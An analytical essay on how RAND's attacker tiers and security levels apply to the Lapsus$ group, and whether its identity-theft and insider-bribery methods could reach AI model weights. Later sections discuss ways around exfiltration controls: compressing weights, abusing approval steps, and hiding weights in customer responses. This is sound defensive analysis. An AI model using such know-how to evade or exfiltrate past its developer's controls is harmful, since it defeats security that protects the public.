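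Skill is harder to place. According to ISACA, many experts dismiss the members as "script-kiddies", meaning people who run tools that others wrote. ISACA considers them better than that, but less sophisticated than many other well-known groups. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) describes their techniques as relatively simple, citing social engineering and weak MFA. But taking over a victim's Active Directory requires real competence. The description of OC2's lone professional, "broadly capable in information security", seems fair for the group's best members, though "experienced professionals" would be generous for the rest.

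Lapsus$ was in Nvidia's network for about eight days before the company noticed, and in Sitel's systems for about five. Both intrusions fit within the several weeks that OC2 allows, even with some time added for preparation.

The budget usually fits OC2 too. Members often bought logins for a few dollars, and the Board thought a few thousand dollars could pay for an attack of this kind. One week at the advertised SIM-swap rate of $20,000 would cost twice OC2's whole budget, but that rate may overstate the cost of an attack, because it was only an offer and one insider could help with several attacks.

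RAND assumes that OC3 attackers have "major preexisting cyberattack infrastructure". Lapsus$ used rented cloud servers and lost at least one to the FBI. It also had little of the organisation that the word "syndicate" implies. Joyce calls the attackers loosely organised, and the group let followers on Telegram vote on its next victim, which is close to the opportunism in OC2's title.

A major operation by the whole group therefore fits best at the bottom of OC3, and a routine break-in by one or two members fits in OC2. Both placements are approximate because RAND's definitions combine people, skill, time, money and tools without weighting them. Two careful analysts could classify the same intrusion differently. An analyst might equate a team of ten teenagers with a syndicate or with one good professional, depending on which factor they consider most important.

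The OC3 scores also fit Lapsus$ unevenly, because they describe the most capable member of the tier and Lapsus$ was among the least capable. The 4 for zero-days would overstate the group's ability, since the Board learned of none that the group used. The 5 for social engineering is probably about right against a company at SL1. A developer that read only the OC3 column would expect a more technical attacker than Lapsus$.

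### The attacker who buys an insider

A single hacker with $10,000, a few weeks to spare and no previous access to the target developer would be an OC2 operation. If the hacker pays a support worker $5,000 to install a remote-control program on a work computer and leave it running, the hacker gains an employee's access without any change in skill, budget or team.

This operation no longer fits OC2, whose reference attacker has no prior access to the organisation. The hacker started with none but bought it within OC2's budget. The operation doesn't fit the criminal half of OC3 either, which assumes ten professionals and up to $1 million. The other half of OC3 covers insiders, and its typical example is a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems. A support worker may have very little access of that kind. But together, the hacker and the support worker have the skill to turn a minor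 account into a more powerful one, a skill the senior researcher often lacks.

Nevo and colleagues leave insiders out of the threat model for SL2, but call them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level." A developer that prepares only for OC2 would therefore have no programme designed to catch the support worker. A hardware key would help little, since it stops a thief who has only a password but not an employee who logs in with the key and hands over the session. SL2 would still offer some protection. It records every sensitive interaction and restricts access to the weights to the relevant development team, so the hacker would have to get from the support worker's computer to an account with that access.

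RAND's low score for bribery at OC2 may be reasonable, because a typical lone hacker would have to find an employee who is willing to take money, has useful access and won't report the offer. Many hackers would not take that risk, which lowers the score because RAND counts willingness as well as ability. Lapsus$ made the search easier by advertising, so dishonest employees could come forward. Its tens of thousands of followers made it unusual among small groups, but a group needs notoriety more than money to build such an audience.

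Bribery worked for Lapsus$ in the cases that Microsoft found, but Nevo and colleagues don't use those cases in their discussion of it. Their examples are a Cuban agent in US intelligence, an FBI agent who said his motive was money, and two US sailors accused of passing information to China. Spies like these work for states, so we can learn little from them about what a small criminal group can buy.

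The same discussion gives a reason to think recruitment can be easier than it sounds. An outsider can hide who they are and what they want, and an employee might take a bribe without knowing it, believing that somebody is paying them to try out a new product. A lone hacker could use that story as well as a spy could.

None of this shows that the true figure for OC2 is above 20%. Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$ bought access but did not publish how many employees refused. But if the figure is even slightly above 20%, the first defences against bribery would move from SL3 down to SL2 under the scoring rule.

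### The defender's reply

A defender of the model can answer that the label doesn't matter to a developer at SL3. RAND knew that OC3 was a mixed category, so SL3 includes every measure needed against any attacker in that category. A developer that is ready for both crime syndicates and insiders is also ready for a weak hacker working with a weak insider. RAND also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices, which fairly describes an identity attack.

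The measures in SL3 support this reply. At SL3, developers check the background of every employee and screen those with access to the weights every six months. Nobody can read the weights directly, including people who work with them every day. Nevo and colleagues suggest several ways to arrange this, such as a server that accepts any code from approved researchers but sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, someone stealing data continuously for a year would get about 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model.

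SL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 may use such a restricted server, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Each copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive, so a hacker who bribed one of the 20 would still need those approvals. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access further, to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

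Any vendor whose staff could reach sensitive material must also have security as good as the developer's own. Okta reached much the same conclusion after the Sitel intrusion and began managing contractors' devices itself.

This is a strong answer for developers that have reached SL3, but it doesn't apply to those at SL2. Some may have stopped at SL2 because they read the definitions and decided that opportunistic criminals were their main worry. Others will be there only temporarily, since Nevo and colleagues generally advise implementing mature versions of one level's measures before investing in the next. In both cases, the developer could be well prepared for OC2 as RAND defines it and still be vulnerable to a hacker who has OC2's resources and the help of a dishonest employee.

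RAND partly closes this gap by including insider threat programmes among the measures it calls urgent for all frontier AI developers, whatever level they are aiming for. It thought most of these measures were feasible within about a year. A developer that followed this advice would not wait for SL3 to deal with insiders, though a developer that read only the list of measures for SL2 could miss the advice.

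### The 2026 study

In July 2026, RAND applied the same tiers to another asset, algorithmic insights, in a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They reproduced the definitions of OC1 to OC5 word for word, so the boundary between OC2 and OC3 is unchanged. They also kept the five levels of defence but renamed them insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to distinguish them from the levels for weights.

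Twenty experts took part, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half by worksheet. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The list of attack methods grew to 44, of which 38 came from the earlier framework. The six new ones include drawing information out of employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former staff.

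Besides social engineering and exposed credentials, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list badly configured systems, former employees and software suppliers as feasible routes of attack even for OC1. The rating for software suppliers has changed since 2024, when the experts gave OC1 a score of 1 for tampering with outside code that a developer builds into its own. In 2026 such attacks scored highly in every tier, because AI developers depend on open-source software that almost anyone can try to corrupt. Attacks through hardware suppliers still looked much too hard for OC1 and OC2.

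The experts also rated human intelligence as highly feasible in all five tiers and as the most serious category of threat. Bribery is only one of seven methods in the category, so this rating doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 scores, in which a bribe was unlikely to work for OC1 or OC2. Another method is getting a researcher to talk, which costs nothing and can be enough to steal an insight, though not a file of weights. The 2026 finding is a reason to ask the experts about bribery again, but it doesn't show that they have changed their minds.

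Differences in method make the two sets of scores hard to compare. In 2026, each expert gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether a method was feasible for a tier, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a 1-to-5 scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts considered the attack feasible, but not necessarily that it would succeed more than 80% of the time, as a 5 meant in 2024. The panels also differed, with three human intelligence specialists among the 20 experts in 2026 and two insider threat specialists among the 32 in 2024. Some of the greater concern about people in 2026 may therefore reflect the panel's makeup.

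The new levels introduce some protections against insiders earlier. ISL2 includes exit procedures for departing employees, security training and a safe way to report wrongdoing. Screening of new hires and monitoring for unusual behaviour still begin at ISL3, although they are more likely to expose an employee who has sold access.

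## Does a scale based on resources underrate persistence?

Lapsus$ ranks low in RAND's tiers because it had few people and little money. But an executive whose company had a run-in with the group told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that its members were "not leet, just damn persistent" ("leet" is hacker slang for "elite"). The executive called them "Advanced Persistent Teenagers", a play on "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's usual term for state hacking groups.

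If persistence can make up for a lack of skill and money, a scale built on resources will rank such attackers too low. There are four separate arguments for this view:

- A score in RAND's model covers one operation, but attackers can try many times.
- Reckless attackers take risks that deter professionals.
- Attackers can buy access that they couldn't have gained themselves.
- A single scale merges skill, money, access, motive and patience, which don't rise and fall together.

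### Repeated attempts

According to the executive, Lapsus$ kept pressing a few employees until one let it in. It then read the company's guidance for new staff, enrolled its own device for MFA and copied what it could.

RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is then 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

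A 10% chance falls within RAND's lowest score, which covers everything up to 20%. That range is too wide to be much use for judging repeated attempts. Over 20 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success each time gives an 18% chance of at least one success, while a 20% chance each time gives 99%. Both would get a score of 1, and under RAND's rule neither would require a defence at that tier.

RAND warned that the chances of a successful attack add up over many operations, but its rule for assigning defences uses the score for a single operation, so the warning doesn't affect which defences a level contains. A developer that expects 20 independent operations a year and wants at most a 5% chance that any succeeds would have to hold each operation's chance of success to about 0.26%, but RAND's scale gives 0.26% and 20% the same score.

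However, OC2's lone hacker has several weeks, enough time to call dozens of employees, and the score for social engineering presumably covers the whole campaign. In the 2020 break-in at Twitter, for example, teenagers phoned customer service and technical support staff and told them to reset their passwords. Many of the employees reported this to the security team, but a few (Wired guessed between four and eight) typed their passwords and MFA codes into a fake website. In RAND's terms, this was one successful operation, regardless of how many calls failed.

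The scores therefore already include much of what made Lapsus$ persistent. They don't include how many separate attackers will try, or how often the same ones will return. The levels have the same limitation. SL2 should probably stop "most" opportunistic professionals, and a system that stops nine out of ten would meet that definition. If 20 of them tried independently, at least one would probably get through.

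### One victim or any victim

Attempts on the same company are unlikely to be independent, because some companies are much better defended than others. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that organisations with several mature layers of defence resisted this kind of attacker best.

Suppose that half of all companies are immune to a method and that each attempt on the others has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Making 20 attempts on that company raises the chance to only about 49% (0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20) ≈ 0.49), because no number of attempts will work if the company is immune.

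An attacker who doesn't mind which company falls can avoid this problem by choosing a new one at random for each attempt:

| Assumption | 20 attempts on one company | One attempt on each of 20 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 10% chance | 88% | 88% |
| Half of companies are immune, and attempts on the rest have a 20% chance | 49% | 88% |

Such an attacker also has good reason to move on quickly. After ten failures against one company, the chance that it is vulnerable at all has fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the next attempt has only about a 2% chance of working. Somebody who wants a particular company's secrets has to carry on at those odds or find another method.

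Lapsus$ mostly behaved like an attacker who would take any victim, since it moved quickly from target to target and let its followers vote on the next one. Its list of famous victims is therefore poor evidence of how likely any particular company was to be breached. An AI developer should expect its own risk to be lower than the list suggests, at least from attackers who have no special interest in it.

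The calculated risk is higher for AI developers as a group. Suppose an attacker wants a frontier model from any developer and makes four attempts on each of five developers. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success is about 83%. Each developer can reasonably think its own risk is moderate, even though the public faces the risk that the weakest of them fails.

These percentages apply to a single step, such as getting into an employee's account. Stealing weights takes several more steps, so the chance of a complete theft would be lower.

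### Learning from failure

Failed attempts can also make later ones more likely to work. In 2020 KrebsOnSecurity described callers who learned details from every employee who turned them down, such as the company's names for its internal systems or who reported to whom, and so sounded more convincing on the next call. If a caller's first call has a 5% chance of success and the chance rises by one percentage point with each call, the chance that at least one of 20 calls succeeds is about 96%. Without the learning, it would be 64%.

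Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and that each failure has a 20% chance of being reported and leading the company to block the method. Each attempt then has an 18% chance (90% × 20%) of ending the campaign in failure. The attacker eventually succeeds about 36% of the time (10 ÷ 28), and planning more attempts barely changes this.

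The numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests that persistence helps an attacker most against a company that doesn't notice or act on failed attempts. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Lapsus$ broke into T-Mobile several times in March 2022, so the company evidently had not closed every route after the first intrusion. The effect of persistence depends partly on how quickly the defender responds, which a tier model that ranks only the attacker leaves out.

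### Attackers who don't mind being noticed

State hackers usually want quiet, lasting access, and ransomware gangs want to spread through a network before they strike. The executive who spoke to KrebsOnSecurity thought Lapsus$ cared about neither and instead asked, "What can these 2-3 accounts get me in the next 6 hours?" Companies had not designed their defences for that approach. A stolen account is often useful only until its owner logs in, but an attacker who doesn't bother to hide can do a lot of damage before anyone responds.

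Motherboard, a technology news site, made a similar point during the campaign. Some security professionals would normally consider deceiving support staff and buying stolen logins low-level threats, it said, but the risk depends on a hacker's audacity as well as their sophistication.

RAND's scores account for an attacker's willingness, but each tier gets only one score per method, so a cautious hacker and a reckless one with the same skills get the same score. RAND asked experts to score the attacker in each tier who is "most capable" of the method, and it isn't clear whether that means the boldest. If the experts imagined a lone hacker who is afraid of prison, the low OC2 score for bribery would be too low for a teenager without that fear.

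This is a fair criticism of the tier model, but it tends to leave out the drawbacks of recklessness, and treating boldness simply as extra strength would also be a mistake. The group's boasting helped Microsoft cut it off, and KrebsOnSecurity concluded that the leader's obsession with stealing and leaking source code led to the group's undoing. A reckless attacker can make more attempts but gets less time in each, which matters more for stealing an AI model that takes up terabytes than for stealing a password or a few pages of notes.

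### Access for sale

In 2022 Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, told a US congressional committee that Lapsus$ had shown that teenagers with only $25,000 could get into organisations with mature security. That sum is two and a half times OC2's budget but only 2.5% of OC3's. KrebsOnSecurity, which reported the testimony, doesn't explain how Yoran arrived at the figure, so it is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

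A budget is a poor guide to ability when attackers can buy the results of other people's work. Somebody who pays a few dollars for a stolen login benefits from malware that others wrote and servers that others run. RAND makes a comparable point about states. An analyst might put the cost of an attack at $500,000 because developing or buying the necessary browser flaw costs that much, but a state that already has such flaws pays far less to use one. Criminal markets give small groups some of the same advantage, because sellers can spread their costs over many buyers.

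RAND also gives examples of cheap tools for attackers with little skill. A $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a device. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits made for testing a company's defences, let people with very limited expertise search systems for a wide range of known flaws.

The scores already account for much of this for stolen logins, but not for insiders who can be bought cheaply. The argument about bought access is therefore strongest at the boundary between OC2 and OC3, as in the case of the lone hacker who pays a support worker.

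Yoran and the Cyber Safety Review Board drew a different lesson from the same attacks. They asked what a better-resourced attacker could do if a loosely organised group with teenage members could get into well-funded companies. This reasoning relies on a scale like RAND's, on which stronger attackers can do everything that weaker ones can. They complained that the defences were too weak, which could be true even if every attacker is in the right tier.

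### One scale for several qualities

RAND's single scale leaves out motive and reflects patience only through the time allowed to each tier. Two groups in the same tier may therefore want quite different things and keep trying for very different lengths of time.

RAND presented the scale as a simplification. It reasoned that developers and policymakers want to match more dangerous models with stricter security, and need a series of steps to do so. General security frameworks have instead moved in recent years towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND preferred levels that outsiders can compare, but it acknowledged that a prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs and towards a predefined list.

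RAND's advice does guard against some of this. RAND warns that spending more on defences against malicious code does not compensate for gaps in defences against bribery or physical intrusion. At SL2 the priority is to leave no blind spots, and RAND's examples of what to get right are email security, password policies and MFA. At SL3 a developer has to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying a system than the people who built it, an assumption that accounts for patient attackers. A security team that concentrated on zero-days and neglected its help desk would be ignoring this advice.

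The risk is greater when people reduce a company's security to one label. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the most capable AI systems, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 and focuses on the gap above that level. That may be the right focus for defending against states. But even though the levels are cumulative, a company can be "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and still have a help desk that resets MFA for anyone with a convincing story. An identity attack may need only one such omission. Anyone who plans upwards from the label could miss it, even though checking RAND's lists would have revealed it.

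### Three scales instead of one

One alternative is to rate an attacker's qualities separately. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written by the US government's standards agency for organisations of all kinds, has separate scales for capability, intent and targeting. Each runs from very low to very high. Lapsus$ would probably get these ratings:

| Quality | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
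| Capability | Moderate | Some expertise and resources, and several successful attacks |
| Intent | Low | Sought sensitive information without worrying about detection |
| Targeting | Low | Chose targets of opportunity among well-known companies |

On NIST's scale for intent, an attacker who isn't concerned about detection belongs in one of the two lowest levels. Higher ratings go to attackers who want a lasting foothold or mean to cripple an organisation's main work. Anyone who thinks that RAND underrates reckless attackers will therefore object to NIST's scale too, because recklessness lowers an attacker's rating for intent.

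The ratings would also vary between attacks. Deleting data from Brazil's health ministry could justify a much higher intent rating. The attempt to reach Okta's customers through Sitel resembles the highest level of targeting, which includes attackers who go after an organisation's suppliers and partners.

More usefully, NIST's method separates two likelihoods that RAND's scores combine. An organisation first estimates how likely somebody is to start an attack, then how likely the attack is to do harm once it has begun. Lapsus$ could score high on the first and lower on the second, which would describe a persistent but careless attacker fairly well. However, the guide assumes that attackers won't start something they don't expect to succeed at. That assumption fits a spy agency better than it fits a group whose followers voted on its targets.

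The organisation then has to combine the two figures. NIST suggests several ways, such as taking the larger, the smaller or a weighted average, and asks organisations to state which one they use.

The rule for combining ratings can matter more than the ratings themselves. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart show this in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?* with Cyber Prep, a method developed at the US research organisation MITRE. It rates capability, intent and targeting from 1 to 5, in terms very close to NIST's. In one example, a deranged person with no training who is fixated on harming a government agency gets 1 for capability, 5 for intent and 3 for targeting. An organisation that uses the highest rating would prepare for a level 5 attacker, and one that uses the lowest would prepare for level 1. An organisation that assumes strong intent will lead an attacker to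 become more capable would prepare for level 3.

Adding dimensions doesn't automatically raise Lapsus$'s rank. The group would get roughly 3, 2 and 2 on the same scales, so its overall level would be 3 if set by the highest rating and 2 if set by the lowest. That is close to its place in RAND's model, at the boundary between OC2 and OC3. The two models' levels aren't equivalent, but they are similar here because Cyber Prep's level 2 includes small, loosely affiliated groups and its level 3 includes professional organised crime.

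Bodeau and colleagues' scale improves the description in one respect, because it counts skill with people as a capability in its own right. They give a 3 for capability to a criminal organisation that has no hacking operation of its own but has long experience in finding employees it can recruit or blackmail. RAND's tier definitions mention hacking infrastructure and existing access, but not the ability to recruit insiders cheaply.

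The extra detail requires many more estimates. Three scales with five ratings each allow 125 combinations. Scoring RAND's 38 methods for every combination would take 4,750 estimates, compared with 190 for its five tiers. Many combinations are unlikely enough to ignore, but developers would have to decide which ones, and they might decide differently.

### Intel's library of attackers

*Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007), from the chip maker Intel, describes 22 types of people who might harm the company, from government spies to untrained employees. It defines each type by eight attributes: intent, access, intended outcome, legal and ethical limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. Casey later wrote to a mailing list of the standards body OASIS (2016) that the team could find no existing system that described attackers "objectively and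 orthogonally". Orthogonal attributes can vary independently, so a high rating for skill doesn't imply a high rating for resources.

Lapsus$ has traits of several types. It resembles the Sensationalist, who will use any method to gain notoriety, and the Cyber Vandal, who breaks into systems for the thrill. It also had some of the Thief's opportunism and interest in money. It fits poorly with the Mobster, who runs a criminal organisation with significant resources, although the Mobster is the type closest to the title of RAND's OC3.

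Some of the library's attributes are also hard to assign. A "team" has a leader and persists for a long time, usually in one region, whereas a "contest" is a brief and perhaps anonymous collaboration, such as a race to break into something. Lapsus$ had a leader but was spread over at least two continents and did not last long. Casey expected such difficulties and advised risk managers to start from the attributes rather than the names, because people have preconceptions about words like "spy" and "hacker". The same advice would help anyone who reads only the title "cybercrime syndicates" in RAND's model.

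The original library left out motive because Intel's analysts thought their defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money. They changed their minds after using it. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that motive affects which targets an attacker chooses, and how hard and how long they try. Someone who hacks for fun may attack intensely but soon lose interest, while a spy with a cause may work quietly for years. People who want notoriety don't need secrecy, so the damage they do can be extreme.

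RAND's scale doesn't show what this implies for model weights. According to Casey, a profit-driven criminal generally takes what is easy to turn into cash, and an attacker who wants notoriety ignores anything that won't attract attention. The weights of a famous AI model might be hard to sell, but stealing them would attract attention. A group like Lapsus$ may therefore want them more than a richer gang would, although the gang could still demand a ransom.

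An attacker's motive also affects how much harm a theft does. Lapsus$ eventually published what it took from most of its victims. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, whereas a group that posts them online makes them available to every other attacker. RAND's tiers rank operations by their capacity to steal weights, so a theft by a low-tier attacker wouldn't necessarily do less harm.

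Nearly two dozen senior specialists spent hundreds of hours building Intel's library of attacker types, and Intel reviewed its ratings of them every six months. The eight attributes allow more than 30,000 combinations, so Casey's team deliberately kept the number of types small. Before the library, assessors considering an internal spy could spend days or weeks on different combinations of money and skill. One manufacturing project team estimated that the ready-made types cut its assessment time by 30%.

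The library suits a company that wants to understand its own attackers, but it would be an awkward basis for a public promise. A regulator can compare "We can stop OC3" with another developer's promise, even though it is vague. "We can stop the Sensationalist and the Thief but perhaps not the Mobster" is harder to compare because these attacker types have no obvious order, and it gives little idea of how strict the security must be.

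### Changes that would keep the tiers

RAND's 2026 extension of its model to algorithmic insights changed the asset and the defences but not how the model ranks attackers. It therefore doesn't address the objections about persistence or risk appetite.

Developers could account for persistence without giving up the single scale. They could first divide the lowest score, so that a method that works one time in ten no longer gets the same score as one that works one time in a thousand. They could then estimate how many operations to expect from each tier in a year and calculate the combined risk. They would have to guess at the number, but the present rule in effect assumes one operation per tier a year.

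Another change is to ask the experts NIST's two questions separately: how likely is an attacker in this tier to try the method, and how likely is the method to work? The gap between the answers would show where professional attackers' caution lowers a score. A reckless group is most likely to get past defences that rely on that caution.

RAND could also let each tier's budget pay for access. OC2's hacker would still start with no access to the target but could spend some of the $10,000 buying it from a support worker. The experts would then have to explicitly consider a low-budget attacker with purchased access, instead of leaving that case between OC2 and OC3.

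All three changes could move some measures against insiders from SL3 to SL2 and make SL2 more expensive. Some developers might reasonably decide that the extra cost isn't worth it for their less dangerous models. They would at least know they were accepting a risk from people with $10,000 as well as from crime syndicates.

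## Could the same methods reach an AI developer's model weights?

The methods of Lapsus$ would probably get an intruder into an AI developer's network, and often as far as source code, internal messages and research ideas. Copying the model weights is harder because the intruder would need an account that few employees have, a colleague's approval, a way around software that blocks exporting the weights, and enough time to transfer them. Together, these barriers should usually stop a group like Lapsus$, but research work and serving customers make them hard to maintain.

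### How far the analogy holds

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, cited the break-ins at Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta as a warning to AI developers. He described Lapsus$ as the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop, and guessed that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. That guess is almost three years old, and Ladish made it as an outsider, having left Anthropic in 2022.

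The comparison with Lapsus$'s victims works well for initial access. Like other technology companies, AI developers depend on laptops, email, Slack, shared documents and code repositories, and training AI models doesn't make their help desks harder to deceive. AI developers also run machines that collect training data, train models and respond to customers' requests. Ladish argued that this complexity helps attackers, because it is difficult to separate so many systems well enough to keep a failure in one from spreading.

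The comparison with Lapsus$ works less well for the later steps of an attack. The group took source code from Nvidia and Microsoft, which many engineers have to open and copy to do their jobs. Hardly anyone needs to copy model weights. Customers and most employees only need to send the model an input and get an answer back, so a developer can restrict access to the weights in ways that would make a code repository unusable.

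Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an account of the company's defences against non-state thieves, lists six routes of attack, of which four concern getting in, one gaining more access, and one copying the data out. Lapsus$ was good at getting in and sometimes good at gaining more access. It also copied a lot of data, but nothing in its record involves a file of several terabytes protected by controls designed to stop it from being copied out.

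### What a stolen identity inherits

RAND and Anthropic describe similar barriers between an employee's login and the weights. An intruder who takes over the login gets past some of them automatically.

| Barrier | How it works | What the intruder inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted accounts | The weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and only the staff who need them have access | The employee's permissions, which usually don't include the weights |
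| Hardware key | The employee confirms each sensitive action, or any action more than about a minute after the last confirmation | Nothing with only a password; a brief opening with control of the employee's computer |
| Approval by several people | A second person has to agree to each request, and access then expires | The right to ask, and the trust of colleagues |
| Restricted interfaces | Software runs the model without releasing its weights | Use of the model, but no copy |
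| Monitoring | Software and security staff look for unusual activity | A normal-looking login, but not normal-looking traffic |
| Limits on outgoing data | The connection carries only a small amount per hour or month | The employee's allowance |

Frequent checks with a hardware key would have made the Okta intrusion harder. If the system had required a touch of the key every minute, the attackers would have had to act just after the support engineer touched it. A bribed employee, however, could have touched the key for them.

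Requiring a second person's approval doesn't reliably keep intruders out. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights has to give a reason and get authorisation at the time of the request. An intruder using a researcher's account can also give a reason, and a busy colleague may believe it, just as help-desk staff believed callers who asked for a password reset.

An intruder with two accounts might approve their own request. This is plausible, since Lapsus$ reportedly took over two accounts at Nvidia. RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an attacker can't use several employees' computers to propose and approve a change overnight. But it puts this measure in SL4, the level for state attackers. SL3 requires security staff to review sensitive actions, which should catch some of these attempts.

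Restricted interfaces are the biggest difference from the 2022 cases because they prevent even people authorized to work on a model from copying its weights. A researcher adjusting a model might get one function that passes data forward through the model and another that passes corrections back, neither of which returns the weights.

Such functions are hard to design safely, and an intruder who gains access to the interface could exploit their flaws. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time could reveal them all if someone called it enough times. RAND warns that a function that lets researchers measure the model's error with any formula they choose could also leak the weights.

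Even a perfect interface lets an intruder use the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key in 2026 and used one of Anthropic's most capable models outside their assigned work, but nobody took any weights.

An administrator's login is probably the most dangerous one to lose. An attacker who controls the user directory or the whole cloud system, as Lapsus$ did at some of its victims, may be able to grant access to the weights, appoint new approvers or relax a network limit. If one directory governs all six barriers, an attacker who controls it can defeat them all at once.

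RAND's requirement for independent layers of defence addresses this, since anyone testing each layer has to assume that every other layer has already failed. At SL4, hardware also enforces the limits on outgoing data, for example through cables that can't carry more, so no login can raise them. Developers at SL3 should find out whether the people who can reset passwords can also raise the data limit.

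### How long a copy takes

RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models take up terabytes. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, which takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. Two intruders with the same login and skill could therefore need very different amounts of time, depending on the connection speed.

A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could move at most about 188 gigabytes, or 9% of the model, in the 25 minutes the Okta attackers had. At that speed, the eight days or so the group may have spent inside Nvidia would be enough for more than 40 copies. At 1 megabit per second, eight days would be enough for only 86 gigabytes.

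These figures assume the thief takes the file as it is, but a thief can compress it first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small open model to about a sixteenth of its size, then trained it briefly to repair the damage. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Companies need to run compressed models efficiently, so they don't normally compress them this far, but a thief can restore the model slowly after stealing it.

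| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full size (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| One quarter (500 gigabytes) | 67 minutes | 46 days |
| One sixteenth (125 gigabytes) | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| One hundredth (20 gigabytes) | Under 3 minutes | 2 days |

If compressed to a sixteenth of its size, the model could be transferred within the 25-minute window. Brown and colleagues think that compression by a factor of 100 or more is possible, and that larger models may be easier to compress. Their evidence from a model with 70 billion weights is how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the repaired model.

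The table also leaves out the work before the transfer. The thief has to be able to read all the weights and compress them inside the developer's systems, which takes computing power and risks detection. Compression also requires knowledge of machine learning that Lapsus$ never showed, although a published method makes this less of an obstacle. Some developers already store models in a reduced form, so compression would shrink them less.

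Shorter transfers also give defenders fewer chances to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, *p*, so a thief goes undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, the chance of finishing undetected is about 1 in 13,000 for a thief who needs 185 days and about 54% for one who needs 12.

RAND advised developers to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, and to set limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its stored size. Some models use only part of their weights for each input, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities.

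### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works even when nobody recognises the intruder, so a stolen login is much less help against it. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests at most 50 accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte of output a month. A thief with one of these accounts would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. With all 50, the thief would need 20 months, or five weeks if the model were compressed to a sixteenth of its size. The limit therefore protects well against one stolen identity, but much less well against somebody who controls the directory.

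Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, calling them "preliminary" and giving no figure. It expected them to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. The work also required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limiting how much data a server can send out. Some considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously obstruct legitimate users. Both views are plausible, because how much a limit obstructs work depends on what the server is for. A research server can do useful work while sending out very little, but one that answers customers has to send out all its answers.

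Suppose a service has a million users who each receive 10 pages of text a day, the amount Brown and colleagues assume for a text-only service. At 500 words a page and six bytes a word, it sends out 30 gigabytes a day, more than the 20 gigabytes the two-terabyte model would take up if compressed to a hundredth of its size. Images, audio and video would add far more. An intruder who controlled the server could create fake customer accounts and hide pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them, although only a small part of the traffic would be available for this.

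*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes one defence, in which a separate server checks a random sample of a model's answers. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. This server is easier to protect than the one that serves customers because it only has to send out a verdict. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that the outputs come from a particular set of weights.

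Lapsus$ is not known to have done anything like hiding weights in a model's answers to customers. The group downloaded code repositories quickly and in bulk. Traffic limits and alarms work best against thieves who, like Lapsus$, don't try to stay below a threshold.

Complete isolation would go further, but in May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down its work, but these lacked the physical security that full isolation would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

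### What is easier to steal

Bandwidth limits that protect weights do little to protect smaller assets. At 1 megabit per second, the 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code that Lapsus$ published would take about three and a half days to copy, and a one-megabyte design document would take eight seconds.

| Asset | Typical size | Who needs it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Few people directly, but every server that runs the model | Run the model at once, given enough computing power |
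| Source code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Many engineers | Publish it, study it for flaws, search it for passwords |
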